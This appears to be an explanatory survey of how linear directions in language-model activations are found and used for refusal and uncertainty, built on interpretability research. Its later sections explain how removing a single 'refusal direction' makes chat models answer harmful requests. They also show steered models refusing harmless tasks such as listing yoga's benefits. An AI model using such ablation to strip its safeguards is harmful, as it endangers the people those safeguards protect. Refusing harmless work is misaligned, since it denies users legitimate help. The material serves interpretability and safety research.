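# Linear Directions for Refusal and Uncertainty in Language Models

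## Activations, directions and linear probes

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changing them along a single direction can change some of its high-level behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one vector in each of 13 open chat models that controls refusal. Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found another single vector that raises or lowers how uncertain the model sounds.

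### How a transformer builds an activation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every token that might come next. The model first looks up a vector for each token. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the token's vector, so the vector is a running total that passes from one layer to the next. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this way of describing transformers.

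Each layer in fact adds twice. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ on entering layer $l$, then, leaving out some details of position and normalisation,

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_1^{(l)},\dots,x_i^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention term uses the activations of token $i$ and of every token before it, and it is the only term that moves information from one token to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network) works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the activation into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

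A vector that layer 10 adds to the residual stream is still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. An experimenter who adds a vector to the stream by hand is doing roughly what a layer does.

Chat models have had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Software wraps each user's instruction in a fixed chat template, which marks the start and end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's reply. Arditi and colleagues measure activations at the template tokens after the instruction. Attention cannot draw on later tokens, so the activation at "kill" in "How do I kill a stuck process?" cannot reflect the harmless ending. Activations at the tokens after the instruction can reflect the whole request, and the model computes the first token of its reply at the last of these tokens. These tokens are also the same in every prompt, so any difference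 between two prompts' activations at the same template token must come from the requests.

### A picture in two dimensions

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the operations. A direction is a vector of length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8). An activation's projection on a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it measures how far the activation extends along that direction. The projection of the activation (2, 1) on (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

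| | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | (2, 1) | 2 |
| After steering with 3 times the direction | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
| After directional ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Steering adds the same multiple of the direction to every activation while the model runs, and a negative multiple shifts them the opposite way. Directional ablation instead subtracts each activation's own component along the direction. This makes the projection onto the direction zero and leaves the perpendicular part of the activation unchanged.

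A linear probe is a classifier or regression that predicts a property from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. To fit one, a researcher collects activations from labelled prompts and adjusts the weights until the sum is high for one class and low for the other. In two dimensions, the classes are two clouds of points and the probe's boundary is a straight line between them. In higher dimensions, the boundary is still flat. The classes are linearly separable if some boundary of this kind divides them without error.

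Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three harmful requests score 2.0, 1.5 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a probe can have an excellent AUROC and still output very inaccurate probabilities.

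Training the probe may matter less than one would expect. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones in 11 models and reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97. They then replaced the trained classifier with a simpler method. They took the mean activation of each class within a subspace of a few dimensions and assigned each new activation to the class with the closer mean. This method's AUROC was within 0.02 of the trained probe's.

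### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a direction might correspond to a concept is older than chat models. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) trained a small network to predict words in broadcast news and examined the vectors it learned for them. Pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. "Apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". On 8,000 grammatical analogies, this arithmetic picked the right word almost 40% of the time, while guessing would succeed far less than 1% of the time. The regularity did not hold consistently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

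The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea from word vectors to the activations of whole models. Its weak form holds that one can read some concepts from activations linearly. Its strong form holds that every concept a model uses is a direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each multiplied by the concept's strength. Under the strong form, a model with 4,000 entries per activation can still represent far more than 4,000 concepts, because the space has room for many more directions that are nearly perpendicular. These directions interfere with each other only slightly as long as few concepts are present at once. Researchers call this superposition. Sparse autoencoders are based on the same reasoning. They are second networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set.

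By 2023 "linear" had at least three meanings, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. It could mean that the differences within matched pairs all point the same way, that a linear probe can measure a concept, or that adding a vector changes one concept without changing others. They proved connections between the three at the final layer, where the model multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix. If matched output words such as "king" and "queen" differ along a common vector, that vector also gives the weights of an ideal probe. If matched contexts ("He is the monarch of England", "She is the monarch of England") differ along a common vector, adding it to an activation shifts the probability of the target concept without affecting concepts that can vary independently of it.

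The probe vector and the intervention vector can differ, however, and training does not fix the angles between concepts, because one can stretch and shear the output-word vectors and apply a compensating change to the activations without changing any probability. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with a different rule, estimated from the model's vocabulary, under which independent concepts are perpendicular and the two vectors coincide. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the account to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. The right angles are probably weaker evidence than they seem. According to a reply on the forum LessWrong, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, they appear almost everywhere, including where the theory gives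 no reason for them, and even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Probe weights and steering vectors are both lists of numbers of the same length, which makes them easy to interchange, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they are different kinds of object. Doubling the scale of one axis doubles the difference between two activations along it but halves the weight that a probe needs there. They also point out that Arditi and colleagues use a single refusal vector in two ways. Adding the vector depends on its length as well as its direction, while ablating it depends only on its direction. Both interventions work, but they are evidence for slightly different claims.

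In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a practical method. They start with a concept, such as honesty, and write two sets of prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in that concept. They record the model's activations on both sets, extract a direction that separates them, and use it to monitor and alter the model. Most work on refusal and uncertainty follows some version of this method.

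Counterexamples refute the strong form of the hypothesis, but almost nothing can refute the weak form, which says only that some concepts are represented linearly, because anyone can say that a counterexample isn't one of them. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that used the hypothesis's name up to the end of 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025, many of which assumed it was true to justify using linear tools. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset for each claim. A network trained on the board game Othello shows why. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A researcher who tested only for black and white would have concluded that the board was not linearly represented. The layer matters too. The proofs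 concern the last layer, but experiments mostly find the clearest probes and the strongest steering near the middle of the network, and nobody has a good explanation for the mismatch.

### Days of the week

The best-known exceptions to the strong form are the days of the week and the months of the year. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that a single direction cannot represent. They found the seven days arranged in order around a circle, and the twelve months around another. Representing the weekly cycle takes two dimensions, because placing the days in order along a line would put two adjacent days, such as Sunday and Monday, at opposite ends.

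Engels and colleagues also showed that models compute with these circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", replaced the day's point on the circle with another day's point, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. The circle is still linear in a looser sense, since it lies in a plane that linear methods can find.

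Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" sits slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Stating a clock time shifted a day by at most about 6 degrees, against gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving the activation part of the way to the next day barely changed the hour that the model predicted for a train. The days behave like seven separate states arranged in a ring. They still do not lie on a single line, so they remain an exception to the idea that one direction represents each concept. Refusal and uncertainty have no obvious cyclic structure, but experiments are needed to show whether one direction is enough for either.

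### Reading, changing and using

A researcher who has found a direction may claim that it can be used to read a property, that it can be used to change a behaviour, or that the model itself uses it. Each claim is stronger than the last and needs its own evidence.

A probe can detect a property by relying on anything correlated with it. If the French texts in a dataset are mostly about men, a probe for French may partly detect whether a text is about men. A property that a probe can detect may also have little influence on the model's output. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat gave the highest probability to the right option about 30% of the time. Zou and colleagues got up to 70% by projecting the same model's activations onto a truthfulness direction and using the result to pick answers. They attributed most of the gap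 to dishonesty. A more cautious description is that the activations contained information that did not determine the model's answer.

Changing a model's behaviour requires intervening on its activations, and a direction that detects a concept well may steer the model badly. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) attributes this to how probes are fitted. Ordinary probes put weight on directions that predict the concept but have little effect on later computation. Restricting a probe to the directions with the largest downstream effect made it much better at steering and only slightly worse at detection. It then often steered about as well as the difference between two mean activations.

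Successful steering does not show that the model normally uses the direction, because a strong enough push may change the output through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. In one experiment, the researchers overwrote a stored value at a single token, and the model applied the correct next operation to the new value, so it was computing from that value. For steering vectors, they test, among other things, whether the direction still works at the size of the difference that occurs naturally, and not only at a strength chosen for its large effect.

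A structure can be easy to read from a model's activations even when the model makes little use of it. GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a circle as clear as Mistral's, but GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 weekday arithmetic questions correctly, and random guessing among the seven days would get 7 right on average.

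## Computing a direction from contrasting prompts

The simplest way to find a direction is to run a model on two sets of prompts, average its activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is called the difference-in-means direction. It takes a few lines of code to compute, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the prompts.

### From hedged answers to a vector

Ji and colleagues wanted to find a direction for expressed uncertainty, the doubt a reader would infer from a model's words. They had each model answer short factual questions several times, and a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored how much doubt each answer expressed. Each question's score was the average of its answers' scores. The highest-scoring questions formed the uncertain set and the lowest-scoring ones formed the certain set. Ji and colleagues then ran each model on both sets and recorded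 its activations at the last token of each question, at every layer.

Fix one layer, and let $x_j^+$ and $x_j^-$ be the activations for the uncertain and certain questions. The direction $r$ is the difference between the two means, divided by its own length:

$$\mu_+ = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_j x_j^+, \qquad \mu_- = \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j x_j^-, \qquad \delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad r = \frac{\delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert}.$$

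If both sets contain the same mix of football and chemistry questions, the effect of the subject cancels in the subtraction. To classify a new activation $x$, one computes its projection and compares it with the midpoint between the two means:

$$s(x) = r^\top x, \qquad t = \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top(\mu_+ + \mu_-), \qquad \text{predict ``uncertain'' if } s(x) > t.$$

Steering and directional ablation use the same $r$:

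$$x' = x + \alpha r \quad \text{(steering)}, \qquad\qquad x' = x - r\, r^\top x \quad \text{(ablation)}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to the length of $\delta$ moves the average certain activation exactly onto the average uncertain one. The same $\alpha$ can have a strong effect in one model and a weak effect in another. Ji and colleagues found Qwen2.5 much less sensitive than Llama 3.1 or Mistral, and traced this to Qwen's longer activation vectors. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller avoid this problem in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) by setting the strength as a percentage of the average activation length at the steered layer.

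*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that adding a fixed vector takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present, so the result depends on that starting level as well as on $\alpha$. Ablation sets the projection to zero for every prompt, but zero may not be a neutral value. If uncertain activations average 7 along $r$ and certain ones average 5, zero is far outside both classes.

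The last step is to test the direction on prompts that weren't used to compute it. Ji and colleagues computed directions from one dataset, TriviaQA, and used them to steer answers to questions from two others. The steering raised and lowered expressed uncertainty as intended. But a language model had both chosen the questions and scored the steered answers, so the direction might have captured that model's biases. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a direction extracted by another method.

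### Why the best classifier can be a poor steering vector

Suppose that activations have two entries, that certain activations average (−1, 0) and that uncertain ones average (1, 0). Then $\delta$ = (2, 0) and $r$ = (1, 0). Suppose also that both classes are normally distributed and share the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so each entry has variance 1 and the two entries tend to rise and fall together. Along $r$ the class means are 2 standard deviations apart. For normal classes $d$ standard deviations apart, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here that is about 0.92.

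The second entry looks useless, since it averages 0 in both classes. But it shares most of its noise with the first entry, so subtracting some of it makes the first entry easier to read. Linear discriminant analysis, a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, finds the best amount to subtract:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

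Weighting the entries by (1, −0.8) leaves the class means 2 apart but reduces the variance to 1 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6. The separation rises to 2/0.6 = 3.33 standard deviations, and the AUROC rises to about 0.99. With a threshold at the midpoint, the error rate falls from 16% to 5%.

Each direction can also be used to steer, by adding it to an activation. Adding (2, 0) to the average certain activation gives (1, 0), which is the average uncertain activation. Adding (2, −1.6) gives (1, −1.6). Among uncertain activations whose first entry is 1, the second entry averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so −1.6 is 2.7 standard deviations from that average. The weight of −0.8 was useful for cancelling noise, but when the direction is added to an activation, that weight causes a change unrelated to uncertainty.

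Ablating $r$ leaves only the second entry, which has the same distribution in both classes, so no classifier could tell the classes apart from the activation. Ablating the discriminant direction instead leaves the classes 0.94 standard deviations apart along the remaining axis, so a new classifier could still reach an AUROC of 0.75.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, behaves much like the discriminant. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that the two find the same direction if the data are unlimited and the classes have equal covariance.

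### Belrose's worst-case argument

The best steering vector depends on how the later layers use the activation $x$. Suppose they compute a score $\beta^\top x + \alpha_0$ for the concept. For a push of fixed length, pushing along $\beta$ changes the score most, so $\beta$ would be the best steering vector if it were known. In a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose showed that the difference in means is the safest choice when $\beta$ is unknown.

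The argument assumes that the concept has two values, that the model's score is linear in the activation, and that this score predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant guess. It also assumes that the edit adds a vector of fixed length, and that the loss used to measure the predictions is convex and never increases as the score moves towards the correct label, which is true of nearly all the usual classification losses. The labels can be noisy, or can mark a concept that is only correlated with the one the model uses.

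It follows that $\beta^\top\delta$ is positive. If it were zero or negative, the score would average no higher on positive examples than on negative ones. Replacing each example's score with its class average cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average would not raise it either, because neither class's score would move away from its correct label. The result would be a constant score whose expected loss is no higher than that of the model's score, which contradicts the assumption.

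Belrose also proves the converse, that only a push along $\delta$ raises the score for every $\beta$ that can beat a constant guess. Any $\beta$ with $\beta^\top\delta > 0$ can do this after suitable rescaling and shifting, so the unknown $\beta$ could lie anywhere in the half of the space on $\delta$'s side. A steering vector that is not parallel to $\delta$ has a component perpendicular to $\delta$. Some $\beta$ in that half of the space has a large component pointing the opposite way, so adding the steering vector lowers the score when it should raise it.

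In the two-dimensional example, suppose the later layers compute a score by weighting the entries by (1, 2). This score detects uncertainty poorly, though better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.69. Adding a vector of length 1 along $r$ raises the score by 1, but adding one of the same length along the discriminant direction, (0.78, −0.62), lowers it by 0.47.

The guarantee is weaker than "worst-case optimal" suggests. It covers the sign of the effect but not its size, since $\beta$ could be almost perpendicular to $\delta$. It assumes the true class means are known, but researchers can only estimate them. It also applies only to a linear score, while an activation passes through many nonlinear layers before it affects the model's choice of word. A later post by EleutherAI proves a similar result for erasing a concept.

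### Comparisons with trained probes

Experiments mostly agree with the theory. Marks and Tegmark computed directions from simple true and false statements, then shifted the activations of LLaMA-2 models to make them label false Spanish translations as true and true ones as false. They scored each intervention from 0, for no effect, to 1, when the model labelled a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as a true one. Using statements about cities, the difference in means scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression scored 0.13, although the two classified the translations about equally well. Across all the directions from true and false statements, the difference in means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. Its lead was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the same test gave 0.58 against 0.55, and logistic regression was better at making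 true statements look false.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods more broadly, using 500 concepts, two Gemma-2 models and 144 training examples per concept. It tested how well each method detected a concept in text and steered the model to include that concept in its answers. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that fails on any one scores badly.

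| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference in means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means steered more than twice as well. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked far better than either. The concepts came from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, and many were close to particular words, so these scores may not carry over to broad behaviours such as refusing or hedging. The two methods also don't always detect equally well. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and a linear support vector machine separated true from false statements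 most accurately, and the difference in means was only reasonably accurate.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why an accurate probe can have almost no effect on a model. They studied linear regression probes with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Take the axes along which the activations vary independently of each other. On an axis with variance $\sigma^2$, the probe's weight is

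$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, f)}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}(x,f)$ is the covariance of the activation along that axis with the target $f$, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, an axis with tiny variance can receive an enormous weight because of a small chance correlation.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B with people's birth years. For each pair of people, they replaced the first person's component along the probe's direction with the second's, then measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the second person's. The probe without a penalty fitted the birth years best, but using its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a well-chosen penalty, the error fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction they had trained specifically to change the output.

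As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the covariance of the activations with the target, which for two classes is the difference in means. In the two-dimensional example, setting $\lambda/n$ to 1 turns the direction from (1, −0.8) to (1, −0.4), and larger penalties turn it towards (1, 0). The difference in means is therefore an extreme case of a regularised probe. A larger penalty isn't always better, since on birth years the effect weakened again once the penalty became too large.

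### Everything else that differs between the sets

Subtracting two averages keeps every average difference between the sets, including unwanted ones. If questions that draw hedged answers are also longer or about more obscure people, the direction will include length or obscurity too, and collecting more questions of the same kind won't remove them.

Marks and Tegmark had this problem with truth and probability. In their statements about which country a city is in, truth and the probability of the text had a correlation of 0.85. Inserting "not" changed the correlation to −0.63, because a model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". When they computed the difference in means from both kinds of statement, probability largely canceled out, and the direction's effect in the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 0.77 to 0.85. But a direction computed from nonfactual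 text with probable and improbable endings scored 0.70 on the same test. The test used Spanish translations, in which truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, so it could barely distinguish a truth direction from a probability direction.

Contrastive activation addition controls the prompts more tightly. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, write each multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once in the letter of the other answer. They record the activation at the letter and average the differences over all pairs:

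$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[x(q_j, a_j^+) - x(q_j, a_j^-)\Big].$$

The average difference between paired activations equals the difference between the two sets' means, but with pairing, the two prompts in each pair differ only by a single token, the answer letter. If the target answer were always A, the vector would mostly represent A minus B. Assigning the letters at random makes this difference cancel in the average.

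In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for hallucination raised the average probability of the hallucinated answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. The probability of the sycophantic answer (the one that tells users what they want to hear) hardly changed, and adding the vector for sycophancy lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. In open-ended answers, large multiples of the vectors made the writing worse.

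Randomizing the answer letters does not remove every effect of the format. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, balanced A against B, and "Yes" against "No", when they computed their vectors, but the vectors still worked better for some answer formats than others. A vector for accepting correction worked better when the target answer was B, and a vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when the target answer was A. Balancing removes the letter from the average, but the model can still respond differently to the same vector in different formats.

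### Classes defined by the prompt or by the behaviour

A researcher can sort prompts by what they contain or by how the model responds to them. Arditi and colleagues sorted by content, into harmful and harmless instructions. Their direction could represent the harm in the request, the decision to refuse, or both, since the two nearly always occur together in a chat model. Ji and colleagues sorted by behaviour, in this case hedging. This ties the direction to hedging itself, but the sets also differ in whatever makes the model hedge, and each model needs its own sets.

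Nikas and colleagues chose to study ambiguity partly because a question with two readings is ambiguous for every model, while a question that one model can't answer may be easy for another. They paired ambiguous sentences with rewrites that have only one reading, and they kept all the rewrites of a sentence in the same split so that near-copies of training sentences would not inflate the validation results.

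In contrastive activation addition, the researcher supplies both answers to each question, so the classes depend on neither the question nor the model's choice. The vector measures how the model represents text that shows the behaviour, which may differ from how it represents its own decision to behave that way.

### Choosing a token, a layer and a winner

Marks and Tegmark chose which token's activations to use by experiment. They took a prompt ending in a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing the activation at the statement's last word or its full stop, in certain layers, made the model much more likely to answer "TRUE". They computed their directions from activations at the full stop. At the last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes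 reflected the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

Researchers usually choose a layer by trying them all. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering worked best around layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat for all seven behaviours they studied. On their refusal questions, the split between refusing and complying answers was not visible at layer 9 and appeared suddenly at layer 10. Nikas and colleagues looked for the layer where steering changed the model's judgement of ambiguous sentences more than of clear ones. This criterion favours a direction with a specific effect over one that makes the model call everything ambiguous.

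Choosing the vector that scores best on a set of prompts tends to overstate how well it works. Arditi and colleagues computed a vector for every layer and every template token after the instruction, then kept the one that performed best on validation prompts. Five tokens and 32 layers would give 160 candidates. If all 160 were equally good and each measured success rate had an independent random error of 5 percentage points, the highest measured rate would be about 13 points too high. Neighbouring layers give similar vectors, so the real overestimate is probably smaller, but the chosen vector still has to be tested on new prompts. Arditi and colleagues kept their evaluation prompts separate. Wu and colleagues chose each concept's steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

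### How often steering works

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual questions. Tan and colleagues computed vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about an assistant's personality and attitudes, and checked the effect on individual questions in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. In several datasets, steering moved the model away from the target answer on almost half of the questions. Datasets that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other.

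In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. For each behaviour, they also computed a separate vector from each of seven prompt styles. Some styles had the answer already filled in, and others used instructions or examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, but no style clearly steered better than the others.

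Sampling noise can't explain such low similarities, because with 200 to 500 examples, vectors from different samples of the same prompt style had similarities above 0.99. Each style gives a precise estimate of a different direction, so the direction found for a behaviour depends partly on how the researcher wrote the prompts. Belrose's argument makes it less surprising that several of these directions work, since any vector with a positive component along the model's own $\beta$ raises the score.

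Steering was more reliable when the differences for each pair pointed in similar directions and when the two classes overlapped little along the vector. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering is unreliable when adding one fixed vector is too simple to match how the model represents the behaviour. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) also found uneven results across eight datasets, and a method's success often came from only a few of them.

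Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a simple statistic that predicts success. They divide the squared distance between the class means by the total variance within the classes:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}.$$

In the two-dimensional example, this signal-to-noise ratio is 4/(2 + 2) = 1. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the model responded to steering. In artificial data with a known true direction, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched that direction.

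Estimation error is part of the reason. With $n$ independent prompts in each class, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true mean differences is roughly $1/\sqrt{1 + 1/(n \cdot \mathrm{SNR})}$. If the SNR is 0.1, ten prompts per class give a similarity of about 0.71, and 250 give 0.98. A high SNR doesn't show that the prompt sets differ in the intended way, because two sets that differ sharply in length would also have a high SNR. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only multiple-choice questions, so it is still unknown how well the ratio predicts changes in free-form answers, where hedging and refusal occur.

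## Experiments that remove or add the refusal direction

The refusal direction has a large effect on free-form answers, although steering is often unreliable. Many of the tests that show this unreliability use multiple-choice questions. Most later work on the refusal direction builds on a 2024 experiment in which Arditi and colleagues removed and added such a direction in 13 chat models.

### The 2024 experiment

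The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They used another 32 of each kind to pick a single vector that worked both when removed and when added. They call the result an existence proof that each model has at least one such direction, though their method may not find the best one.

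They then ran two tests on new prompts. In the first, each model answered 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, once normally and once with the direction ablated throughout the network. In the second, each model answered 100 ordinary instructions, once normally and once with the vector added at one layer.

The researchers scored the answers to harmful instructions in two ways. The refusal score is the share of answers that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful content, labels as safe. Each score misses some cases. One ablated model corrected a user who wanted proof that the Earth is flat, which is a safe answer without a refusal phrase. Another first declined, then gave the harmful answer.

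In Llama-3 8B, ablation reduced the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. With 100 prompts, the standard errors are below 0.04, so chance cannot explain either drop. The final scores also imply that at least 14 of the 100 answers were safe without containing a refusal phrase, so a model that has stopped refusing doesn't always give a harmful answer. For example, when asked for bomb instructions, the ablated Gemma 7B described something close to a bath bomb.

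Adding the vector made models refuse requests that they normally answer. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also refused to list some verbs in the present continuous because this would be illegal and unethical, according to its response.

The ablated Llama-3 8B no longer turned down requests, but it could still repeat one of its own refusal sentences when asked. The researchers tested this to check whether ablation worked merely by preventing the model from producing the words of a refusal.

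### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary for refusal. The models nearly stopped refusing after ablation, so their refusals on these prompts depended on something that lies along the direction. This could be the decision to refuse or the recognition of harm that leads to it, since removing either would stop refusals. Other things may also be necessary for refusal.

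Llama 2 could still avoid most harmful answers without the refusal direction when given its default system prompt, a block of text placed before the conversation that includes instructions to avoid harmful content. On 159 harmful requests from another test set, HarmBench, the ablated Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without this prompt and 22.6% of the time with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. The ablated Qwen 7B gave harmful answers about 75% of the time even with Llama 2's prompt, so the prompt's wording does not fully explain the effect. Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system prompts in general.

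Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient to cause refusal. A request for yoga's benefits gives the model no reason to refuse, so if it does, the added vector must be the cause. The researchers added the difference between the two means without rescaling it, so the intervention was not unusually strong. The test is still somewhat artificial, because they measured the difference at one token but added it at every token.

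Even if adding one direction is enough to cause refusal, other directions may work too. Belrose's argument implies that many vectors should raise a linear score for refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that steering with geometrically distinct refusal directions had nearly the same effect.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested whether any disturbance of the same size would change the model's decisions. He removed the refusal direction from the output of a single layer of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and gave it 100 harmful requests. The model changed its decision on 50 of them, while removing any of five random directions changed none. The effect was therefore specific to the refusal direction. One would expect removing that direction to reduce refusals, but the model switched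 from complying to refusing in 33 cases and from refusing to complying in only 17. Removing the same direction from the outputs of the layer's components instead stopped OLMo-3's refusals completely. A direction can therefore matter to a decision even when the effect of removing it depends on the method used.

The name "refusal direction" describes only the effect of removing or adding the direction. Arditi and colleagues write that "the semantic meaning of these directions remains unclear" and that the directions could represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

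### Side effects

The loss of refusals would be weak evidence about refusal if ablation had damaged the models generally, so the researchers ran standard benchmarks before and after removing the direction. The table gives accuracy in percent for the largest model in each family.

| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | ARC (school science) | GSM8K (maths problems) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
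| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
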